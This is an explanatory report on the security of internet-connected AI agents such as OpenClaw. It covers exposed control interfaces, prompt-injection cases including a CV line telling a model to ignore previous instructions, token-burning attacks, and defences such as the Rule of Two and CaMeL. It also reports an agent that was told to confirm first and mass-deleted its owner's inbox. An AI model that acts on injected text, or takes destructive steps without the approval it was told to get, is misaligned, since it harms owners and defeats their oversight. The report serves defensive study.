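# Connecting AI agents to the public internet: security exposure, token costs and the limits that contain them

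## What an internet-connected agent exposes

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can read a mailbox, search the web and run commands on a computer, sometimes working for hours unsupervised. OpenClaw, one of the best-known agents, is open source, runs on its owner's computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it spread quickly after its release in November 2025.

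People who run or secure AI agents disagree about how far to connect them to the internet. Some would keep them off the open internet. Others connect them but limit which powers an agent may hold at the same time. A third group connects them widely and relies on the model to resist trickery, with monitoring as a backup. They disagree partly because they use the word "exposed" for several different problems.

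### How the loop works

A language model can only produce text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement: the model puts out a structured request, some other program carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The program that runs this loop is the host, and a tool is any function that the model can request through it. One round goes roughly like this:

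1. The host sends the model the context, meaning all the text for that call: the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools, and everything said and done so far.
2. The model returns either a finished answer or a request for a tool, for example a web-fetch tool with a page address filled in.
3. The host runs the tool.
4. The host adds the result to the context and sends the whole lot again. This goes on until the model stops requesting tools.

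Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, for both input and output. A page that the agent fetches early in a job is therefore charged for in the call that first includes it and again in every later call for as long as the host keeps it in the context. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from this leftover text. Some providers store the history so that the host doesn't have to resend it, but old tool results can still be billed as input to the next call. These charges arise even without an attacker, because an agent needs its earlier results to finish a long task, and a job with twice as many steps tends to cost more than twice as much.

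Anthropic runs its web-search and web-fetch tools on its own servers rather than the owner's machine, so their page requests never pass through the owner's firewall. A single request from the host can trigger several searches before an answer comes back.

### An assistant with an inbox

The inbox assistant is a hypothetical agent that handles its owner's email. It has access to the owner's inbox and permission to send email. It also has a web-fetch tool, a shell that runs typed commands on the owner's computer, and an API key for a paid model. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a paid service at the key owner's expense.

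People already run similar agents. *Agentic Email* (2026) describes agents that read all of a user's mail, decide which messages to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others on their own.

| Power | What it can read | What it can send | What it can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Every message and attachment, including whatever strangers write | Mail to anyone, in the owner's name | Tokens for each message it reads or writes |
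| Web-fetch tool | Any public page | Any text that fits into the address it requests | Tokens for the page, again on each later call that includes it |
| Shell | Any file the owner's user account can open, often the agent's own settings among them | Anything a command can upload | Tokens for the output, plus any paid service whose credentials sit on the machine |
| Model API key | Nothing by itself | The context, to the model provider, on every call | Whatever the account allows |

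The web-fetch tool can send data as well as read pages, because each request goes to whoever runs the server and the address can carry data. Many services reset passwords by email, as *Agentic Email* points out, so an agent that can read and forward mail also has a way into accounts that its owner never connected to it.

### Three different exposures

**Strangers can reach the control interface.** The control interface is the web page or network port through which the owner configures and commands the agent. Jamieson O'Reilly, who breaks into systems professionally to test them, warned that a misconfigured OpenClaw interface on the public internet lets outsiders read the agent's whole configuration file, including every API key and other credential. According to Krebs on Security, he added that an intruder could pull months of private messages and change what the owner sees, and that a cursory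 search had turned up hundreds of exposed servers. The intruder doesn't need to trick the model. This kind of mistake is old, and the established remedies are to require a login or take the interface off the public network.

**Strangers' text can reach the model.** Once the owner of the inbox assistant does that, nobody else can log in, but anyone who knows the owner's email address can still get text to the model by sending an email. OpenClaw's documentation warns that even if only the owner can message the bot, the pages, emails and attachments it reads can carry hostile instructions.

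Something similar happened to Cline, an AI coding assistant, in January 2026. Its developers had set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and any GitHub user could trigger the agent by filing one. An attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several further weaknesses, and thousands of machines ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that their owners hadn't asked for.

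**The agent can contact other machines.** Outbound access is the agent's ability to send them requests or data. Even if a laptop behind a home router accepts no connections from strangers, the inbox assistant on it can still fetch pages, send mail and upload files. Krebs on Security quotes James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show *Risky Business*, as saying that far too many OpenClaw users install it on personal devices without isolating it. His list of precautions includes an isolated network and firewall rules for traffic in both directions.

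An owner can close this exposure and leave the others open. *Agentic Email* describes one person's design, in which the agent has read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and writes its drafts into a plain text file for a human to check. The agent then has no obvious way to send data out, even if a hostile email instructs it to. But the email can still distort a draft or a summary. If the host calls a paid model, the owner still pays for every message that goes into the context. And a control interface left open to the network would give a stranger direct access to the same mail. Such restrictions usually reduce what an agent can do, and the essay acknowledges that this one is far less capable than a full email agent.

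### Prompt injection

Security people call the email trick prompt injection. It happens when a model treats text in an email, page or tool result as an instruction, although the model's owner did not write it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows that line as a command, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as data.

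Mixing up data and commands is an old problem in computing, and engineers have solved it in other systems. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Signaling System 7, standard by the 1980s, stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database can never run the text as a command.

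A language model receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark which parts are data and train a model to give the owner's instructions priority. David C describes such methods as laying a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that doesn't contain one. They can make an attack less likely to work, but they don't give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, and he thinks it very possible that nothing ever will. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

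OpenAI also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), although it sells agents and would gain from saying otherwise.

The inbox assistant has a further problem that better marking would not remove, because its job is to act on what other people's emails ask for. When a colleague proposes a meeting on Tuesday at three, the owner wants the assistant to act on the request. A message claiming that the owner has agreed to forward some password-reset emails can be worded the same way. The difference lies in who may ask for what, and the assistant can't tell that from the text alone. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering than like crude commands to disregard the rules. A filter that looks for known phrases won't catch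 a request backed by a plausible story.

It is less clear how much harm prompt injection does in practice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put it first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year running. It would have missed the top ten if ranked only by recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent injection. That may be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers had not yet tried it much.

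### The key, the bill and the wallet

Like a password, an API key can be used by anyone who copies it. If someone steals the key to a model, they can run computation on it and the provider will bill the owner. An open control interface that exposes the agent's configuration file therefore puts both the owner's secrets and money at risk. An attacker can also try to get at these settings by sending the agent a message. OpenClaw's documentation lists as a red flag a message that asks the agent to paste the full contents of its settings folder.

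A stranger can also spend the owner's money without stealing the key. The inbox assistant spends money whenever it reads something, so a long email costs the owner a little even if it contains no trick.

Causing such costs on purpose is called denial of wallet, and the idea is older than agents. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined it for serverless computing, a form of cloud rental in which customers pay only for the time their code runs. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a site with requests until it stops responding. A serverless site can keep running because the platform adds capacity, which the site's owner pays for. Fake requests sent slowly over months might also pass for real customers and still run up a bill. Kelly and colleagues knew of no public case at the time and worked from simulations. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* later applied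 the term to pay-per-use AI services, where an attacker sends a large volume of requests to someone else's application.

In both of those accounts the attacker has to generate the traffic, but here the victim's own agent can generate it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the content returned by one outside tool, which the agent already has permission to call. The tool returns long but plausible results along with a suggestion to make another call, and the host pays to process all the accumulated results each time. In their tests the most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions. A few dollars is a small loss, but the total would be serious if this happened on every job of an agent that works all day.

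A "token-burning service" can be an always-on agent like the inbox assistant, which uses paid tokens in normal operation, or an outside page or tool that makes visiting agents waste theirs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built the second kind as a tool server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They changed only the text that the server shows to the model, and left the tool's functions and its correct final answer alone. Agents that used it went through long, wordy chains of tool calls, at up to 658 times the normal cost per query, a maximum reached after an automated search for the most expensive wording. Because the final answer is still correct, the owner sees a finished task and has no failure to investigate.

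An agent can run up a large bill without being attacked. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. Many involve retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed step and each attempt adds to the bill. In the worst case, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Khan looked for projects with cost complaints, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. It also doesn't show that faults cost more than attacks, because the $2,150 is one user's total, while the $3.40 comes from a single test session of limited length. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security says in a ReversingLabs article that an attacker and an agent stuck in a loop can both exhaust the budget.

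The cause matters when choosing a defence. A filter for hostile messages won't stop a retry loop, but a spending cap, which refuses further paid calls once a set amount is spent, applies whatever caused the spending.

Faults can also destroy things that no cap protects. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started mass-deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Krebs on Security's report of the incident mentions no attacker.

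## The case for keeping agents off the open internet

Someone who breaks into the inbox assistant gets the mail, the files that the shell can open and the model API key, whereas someone who breaks into an online photo album gets only the photos. The intruder can also give the assistant orders, which it carries out from the owner's computer and in the owner's name. The owner gave one program all these powers because they make the agent more useful, but a single open port (a numbered point at which a program accepts network connections) can then be enough to give an attacker all of them.

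The main argument for keeping agents off the open internet holds even if models are hard to trick. If an agent's control interface has no working login, the agent can't tell a stranger who opens it from the owner. A model that ignored every hostile email would still follow the stranger's orders.

The weaknesses that people have reported in OpenClaw fit this argument fairly well. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 35.3% of them as access failures, such as open gateways, weak logins and agents that exceed their permissions, and 16.7% as injection of all kinds. These figures cover only reported weaknesses, though, and a missing login is probably easier to notice and report than a manipulated model.

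Several security firms argue for keeping agents off the open internet. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, its head of threat intelligence, compares installing such an agent to hiring somebody and giving them access to whatever data is on the machine. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access, and the abuse can pass for normal activity because the agent routinely sends messages and changes files. João Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security firm Bitsight, cites a report by the research firm Gartner that calls the risk unacceptable. He also quotes OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger: "Most non-techies should not install this." SecurityScorecard and Bitsight sell services that find exposed systems, so they benefit from alarm about them, but Steinberger was warning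 people about his own project.

Official advice is less consistent. Belgium's national cyber centre warned of critical vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and stressed how much access the agent needs to the machine it runs on, according to Techzine. In March 2026, Chinese authorities went further and barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that build on it, the security blog CyberDesserts (2026) reports in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. Microsoft advises against running OpenClaw on standard personal or company devices, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*, which still allows running it on a dedicated machine.

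### How OpenClaw installations became public

Steinberger first released the software as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Its host program, the gateway, runs on the owner's machine and connects the model to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) notes that because everything passes through the gateway, an attacker who controls it can reach every component it connects.

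The gateway also provides the control interface, a web page on port 18789. Sources disagree about who can open that page on a fresh installation. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* says the gateway accepts connections from any network by default, while Censys describes a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine. Both may have been right about different copies. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an ordinary installation listens only locally, but the container images, ready-made packages that run in isolation, listen more widely by default. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, lists misconfigured containers, cloud deployment and deliberate choice by the owner as common causes of exposure.

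According to Cruz, an owner who deliberately exposes an assistant to the internet usually wants to reach it from anywhere, so they rent a cheap server and, during set-up, configure the gateway to listen on all networks. Their first attempt to open the control page from outside fails with a security error and a recommendation to use an encrypted connection or a private network. Many owners then look for a way round the error, and Cruz found two common ones.

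A reverse proxy is a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. Placing one in front of the gateway makes every request appear to come from the gateway's own machine. This is dangerous because the gateway approved local connections without further checks by default, as Jamieson O'Reilly explains in Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026). He advised owners who use such a proxy to set a gateway password immediately or specify which proxies the gateway should trust.

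The other way is to switch off the check on which device is connecting. The gateway still requires a password, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Versions released before the last renaming could run with no login. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed that option, but Bitsight's scans showed people still installing the earlier version, Moltbot, afterwards.

The scans also suggest that most of these owners deliberately put the agent on a server. The security firm Hunt.io looked up 2,500 exposed addresses for *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) and traced 98.6% of them to cloud and hosting companies. The figure doesn't show where most people run OpenClaw, because such scans usually miss laptops behind home routers.

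### Counting the exposed installations

Censys saw the number of reachable OpenClaw installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. SecurityScorecard's first report put the number at 40,214, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), published on 9 February. A news story headlined *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported a much higher total from the same firm. The largest figure, 605,904, is the number of entries in an undated public list summarised in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. More than half of the entries are in China, and the list advertises a product for running agents securely.

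| When (2026) | Source | Installations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Title of the control page |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | About 17,500 | Title of the control page, on any port |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Daily scans of port 18789, added together |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | The small icon that the site sends to browsers |
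| 12 February | Mynavi News | 4,765 | A search on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
| February | CyberDesserts, citing SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | Web signatures, at the peak |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | Over 500,000 | "Live checks" by others |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | A Censys search limited to four ports |
| Undated | fanweixiao | 605,904 | A public list of reachable installations |

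The counts differ largely because scanners look for different things. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 installations by page title and 40,214 by icon within about a day, and only 23,505 of the larger group showed an active control panel. The 40,214 installations shared 28,663 network addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so a count of addresses is lower than a count of installations. Cruz's total includes every installation seen on any of 13 days, even those that ran for only an afternoon.

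The choice of port to scan matters even more. Hunt.io found only 47.3% of installations on the default port, 18789, so a scan of that port alone would miss more than half of them. Nearly all the rest used the two standard web ports, often behind a reverse proxy.

This makes it hard to tell whether exposure has fallen. CyberDesserts reports a fall of roughly 53% in six weeks, based on SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 and its own of 63,070. But its search covered only the default port, 18789, and three rarely used neighbouring ports. If the default port's share was still 47.3%, the full total would be about 133,000, almost the same as SecurityScorecard's. The mix of ports may have changed by then, and *ASTELD*'s figure for the same weeks is several times higher. The 31 March count is the latest of these with both an exact date and a published query, and even there it is unclear whether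 exposure had risen or fallen.

A reachable installation may still be well protected. Censys found that most of the control pages it located asked for a credential. These totals count an installation with a strong password and current software the same as one with no login, and a trial copy with no mailbox attached has little to steal. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of its installations as apparently vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run commands on the machine. TechRadar, also citing SecurityScorecard, gives 63%. SecurityScorecard also links many installations to earlier breaches, but only because the organisation behind the server appears in breach records, which doesn't show that anyone broke into the agent.

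Attackers look for these machines. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot, a decoy left open to attract intruders, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some probes skipped the model and targeted the gateway directly. Another honeypot, run by a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, recorded only 52 queries for OpenClaw and other AI services between 10 March and 13 April 2026. These observations don't show how many owners have lost anything.

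### What an intruder could do

The evidence is better for installations without a working login. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated the exposed control interfaces soon after they came to light. In the case MITRE (2026) dates to 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of these interfaces on the public internet. The researcher read credentials for connected services from the configuration file, then used the chat window to have the agent run its skills (add-on instructions and tools). This led to full administrator rights inside the container.

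MITRE doesn't name the researcher, but the case closely resembles O'Reilly's. Mynavi News reports that he obtained an Anthropic API key, Telegram and Slack credentials, and conversation histories from unprotected interfaces. The researcher in MITRE's case needed only an open page and an agent that followed instructions, not a new kind of attack. The case shows what was possible on some machines. A container keeps an intruder away from the rest of the computer, provided the intruder can't break out of it.

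The security flaw CVE-2026-25253 affected even owners whose gateways accepted only local connections. According to SecurityScorecard, when an owner clicked a malicious link, the attacker gained the owner's login credential and full control of the agent. The local-only restriction didn't prevent this because the owner's own browser made the connection. MITRE adds that the attacker could then turn off confirmation requests and run commands on the machine outside the sandbox.

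Hunt.io gives a different account, in which a feature for backing up stored keys exposed them to anyone who could reach the gateway over the network. If that were the whole flaw, setting the gateway to accept only local connections would have prevented the attack. The link-based account is more likely to be right, since MITRE and SecurityScorecard agree on it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) also describes the general weakness behind the link-based attack, in which a badly configured gateway connection sends the login credential to the attacker's server.

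OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January. SecurityScorecard tells owners to update and then replace their credentials, since updating doesn't invalidate any that were already stolen. It also found that 78% of the control pages it examined still carried the older names Clawdbot or Moltbot, and inferred that most installations were running unpatched versions.

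*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* records 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The total partly reflects how closely people were looking, since the first 73 came from one coordinated audit. A later review by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers had fixed everything actionable by September. The software seems to be getting safer, but supporters of isolation can reply that an owner who updates late is still better off if strangers can't reach the gateway in the meantime.

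### Closing off the inbox assistant

An owner who accepts this argument can apply it to the inbox assistant in stages. The easiest is to have the gateway listen only on 127.0.0.1, a local address that other computers can't reach. Scanners then get no answer, and a stranger can't try passwords against the control page. But email still arrives, and a malicious message can still trick the assistant. This also doesn't help against a flaw like CVE-2026-25253. CyberDesserts notes that closing a port removes a machine from the exposure counts but doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do.

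The owner may still want to open the control page while travelling. OpenClaw's documentation recommends doing this through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login on the remote machine and then carries traffic to the local port. A private network such as Tailscale is similar, admitting only the owner's registered devices. Both keep strangers from reaching the gateway directly, but someone could still take over a trusted device or account. The tunnel must also check who is connecting, because one that forwards every visitor to the local port repeats the reverse-proxy mistake. For the same reason, the gateway should keep its own strong password.

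Neither measure limits what the shell can do once someone has tricked or taken over the assistant. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Trust model* page calls this intentional and points owners who need strong boundaries to sandboxing and isolating the machine. The next stage is therefore to move the assistant to a separate computer, or at least a separate user account without administrator rights, and to give it its own mailbox, to which the owner forwards only the messages it should handle.

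With this setup, the shell can no longer open the owner's browser profiles, personal documents or password manager. Because the new mailbox isn't the recovery address for the owner's bank or other accounts, their password-reset emails don't go there. Forwarded mail and any credentials the owner copies to the new machine are still at risk. The machine also has to be kept separate from other services and machines. CyberDesserts found database services on thousands of the servers that ran OpenClaw, and an intruder who comes in through the agent may be able to reach those too. SecurityScorecard recommends dividing the network so that a compromised agent can't move on to neighbouring machines.

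Sharing the assistant undoes some of this work. OpenClaw's developers assume one trusted operator per gateway and tell people who don't fully trust one another to use separate gateways and credentials, ideally on separate machines. Colleagues who share an assistant should assume that each of them can read whatever the assistant can.

The assistant can still send data anywhere. The owner can prevent this by setting the firewall to block all outbound traffic except through an allowlist proxy, a program that forwards requests only to approved destinations. CyberDesserts describes NemoClaw, a security layer from Nvidia, as controlling outbound traffic this way from outside the agent. The proxy needs to run where the assistant's shell can't change its settings. For the inbox assistant, a strict list might contain only the mail server and the model provider. If a hostile email causes the assistant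 to try to upload a folder to an unknown server, the proxy blocks the connection.

Data can still leak through approved destinations. The assistant could attach the same folder to an email, and the proxy would let it through because mail has to work. To prevent this, the owner would have to block sending as well, or have the mail server accept only known recipients. The provider's own web tools bypass the owner's firewall, so the owner has to turn them off separately. Allowlists and sandboxes also have flaws, so a refused connection in one test doesn't guarantee that every unapproved connection will be blocked.

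The last stage is to keep keys where the agent can't read them. Cruz tested his own installation, where the key was on the same machine as the agent. When he first asked the agent for its configuration file, the copy it gave him didn't contain the Anthropic API key. When he asked again, it used shell commands to search settings and other likely places until it found the key, then gave it to him. Hiding a key elsewhere on the same machine does little to protect it if the agent can search with a shell.

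A safer arrangement uses a small relay service on another machine. The assistant sends its model request to the relay without a key, and the relay adds the key and passes the request to the provider. An intruder on the assistant's machine then has no key to copy or resell. They can still send requests through the relay at the owner's expense while they control the assistant, so the relay also needs a spending cap. The same method works for mail. A relay could hold the mailbox password and let the assistant read messages and save drafts, but refuse every request to send.

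### What the restrictions cost

One objection is that keeping an agent off the open internet gives up what people wanted from it. Cruz, who also worries about exposure, writes that OpenClaw with only a model attached isn't fundamentally different from an ordinary chatbot. Its power comes from the services its owner connects. An inbox assistant that can't send mail or look up a train time leaves much of the work to its owner.

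The objection has little force against the first two stages, because nobody needs a public control page to use an agent. OpenClaw's owner can message it over Telegram from anywhere while the control interface stays private, and by default most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. A tunnel takes some effort to set up, but after that the owner loses almost nothing, so even people who want their agents widely connected could accept this arrangement.

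A separate machine costs money and is less convenient, because the assistant no longer has the owner's files to hand. The outbound allowlist restricts the assistant most, and how much depends on the job. An assistant that sorts invoices from twenty known suppliers can do nearly all its work with a short list of destinations. One that plans trips needs hotel and airline sites that the owner can't name in advance, so the proxy will keep blocking it. The open port is a weak reason to keep this second assistant off the web, because its owner can close the port and keep web access, though hostile pages would still be a risk.

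People also sometimes bypass restrictions that annoy them. The owners Cruz describes started with a gateway that refused outside connections, then disabled a check or put a proxy in front of the gateway because they wanted to reach the assistant from outside. Similarly, an owner whose allowlist blocks every second page may switch it off, which would leave them with less protection than a longer list.

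## The case for connecting agents but limiting what they may combine

An assistant that plans trips can't work from a short list of approved sites, and one that answers mail has to read messages from strangers. Some security researchers accept this and connect the agent anyway. They assume that a hostile message will eventually fool the model, so they arrange the agent's permissions so that it can do little damage when that happens.

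*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states the assumption as a conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but the case for limits doesn't need it to hold for every future model. Owners already have enough reason to set limits because they can't rule out a successful attack today, and an attacker who fails with one email can send another. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) predicts that even a model that separated instructions from data well would stop many injections but not all, since an agent still has to act on the data it reads.

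In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should be designed so that untrusted text, once taken in, cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so they design agents for narrower jobs.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

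Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, described the best-known combination to avoid. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities:

- access to the owner's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

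An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed reported cases by blocking the route for sending data out. Owners who combine tools from several suppliers have no vendor to do that, and he advises them to avoid the combination entirely. A single tool can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read bug reports that anyone had filed, open private code and publish proposed changes.

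An agent can leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. Willison counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the agent offers its owner to click. An inbox assistant that can't send mail could still leak a password by putting it in an image address in its summary, if the program showing the summary loads images automatically.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list but defines the properties more broadly. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

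| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | [B] Can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | [C] Can change state or communicate externally |
| Limit | Avoid having all three | At most two per session, or all three under supervision |

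A new session starts with a fresh context, which contains nothing a stranger wrote in earlier sessions. Supervision means that a person approves the agent's actions or that the actions pass some other reliable check.

The Rule of Two's broader wording also covers attacks in which no data leaves. For example, an instruction in a hostile email could make the inbox assistant delete this month's invoices. The trifecta doesn't describe this attack because nothing is sent out. But deleting mail changes state, so an assistant that reads strangers' mail, has access to the inbox and can delete messages on its own breaks the Rule of Two.

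The Rule of Two also has a gap. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that an agent with no private data can still do harm if it combines untrusted input with the power to change state. For example, a research agent that fills in web forms could submit false complaints in bulk. He adds that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs. Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents lesser harms, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

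Some of that misinformation works without a hidden command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. An agent that ranks products has to read what the sellers wrote, and a seller's wording can move a product up the list without giving the agent any instruction. An agent that can only read and report is still vulnerable to this.

### Narrow tools and draft-only mail

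The simplest way to apply these limits is to replace general tools with narrow ones. The inbox assistant's shell can open files, upload them and change settings, so it gives the assistant almost every power in the table. If the owner only wanted the shell for filing attachments, a tool that saves attachments to one folder can replace it.

Restricting an agent's commands isn't always enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that can only find and move files. Instructions in a malicious file could still cause it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. The limits have to cover where the assistant can move files as well as which commands it can use.

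Progent attaches a policy to each agent that restricts which tools it may call and which values it may pass to them, and checks every call against that policy, according to *Agent-Sentry* (2026). Application logic or a policy engine should decide what an agent may do, rather than the model. OWASP's verification standard for AI systems requires this, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't determine which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

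*NOMOS* (2026) compares several of these limits on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents carry out everyday tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. With no defence, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. Tool filtering, which decides at the start of each task which tools the agent may use, cut this to 11.8%. But it also removed tools that the agents needed, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. The NOMOS gate checks each tool call against a written policy. None of the 288 attacks against it succeeded, and the share of tasks completed fell by only 8.3 percentage points.

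These are the developers' own results against a fixed attack, and zero in 288 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test, in which another model kept rewriting the hostile text based on what had worked so far. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Across the models tested, Progent lowered ordinary task success by at most 7 points. Checking every call seems worth that loss, though 7.7% is too high for an agent that can make payments unattended.

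Draft-only mail applies the same idea to the inbox. The assistant saves replies as drafts, and the owner sends them. A relay can enforce this by holding the mailbox password and blocking the assistant from sending. An instruction to the model is weaker protection because an attacker can try to override it.

### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents that must do more than save drafts. In several, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. With plan-then-execute, for example, if the owner asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the model plans to read the calendar and then email that manager, and the host runs only those two steps. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can still change the email's contents.

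One suggested design for work on many documents gives each document to a separate model call that has no tools. When an agent collects the month's invoices, for example, each call answers only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice, and a different model then writes to the accounts department. A hostile file can still be wrongly included, but it can't change the task, because a yes or no can't carry instructions to the second model.

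*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed a more general version for a personal assistant. A privileged model takes the owner's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It puts its answers into labelled containers, which the privileged model can pass along without reading their contents.

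An attacker can still change the data that the plan uses. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

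1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language: get the last email, have the address extracted, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address and has to return it in the form of an email address.
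4. The interpreter stores the address and tags it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the owner trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the owner.

A hostile email can still produce a false address, but the policy check catches it unless the attacker's address is already on the trusted list. The tags, called capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data, so a policy can stop a private document from going to anyone else.

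### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. They also tested their own agent, RANDORI, which is similar but is backed by a mathematical proof that its tracking works.

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 48 per model | Attacks that succeeded, in completed runs |
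|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 and 34 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 and 18 | 0 of 588 |
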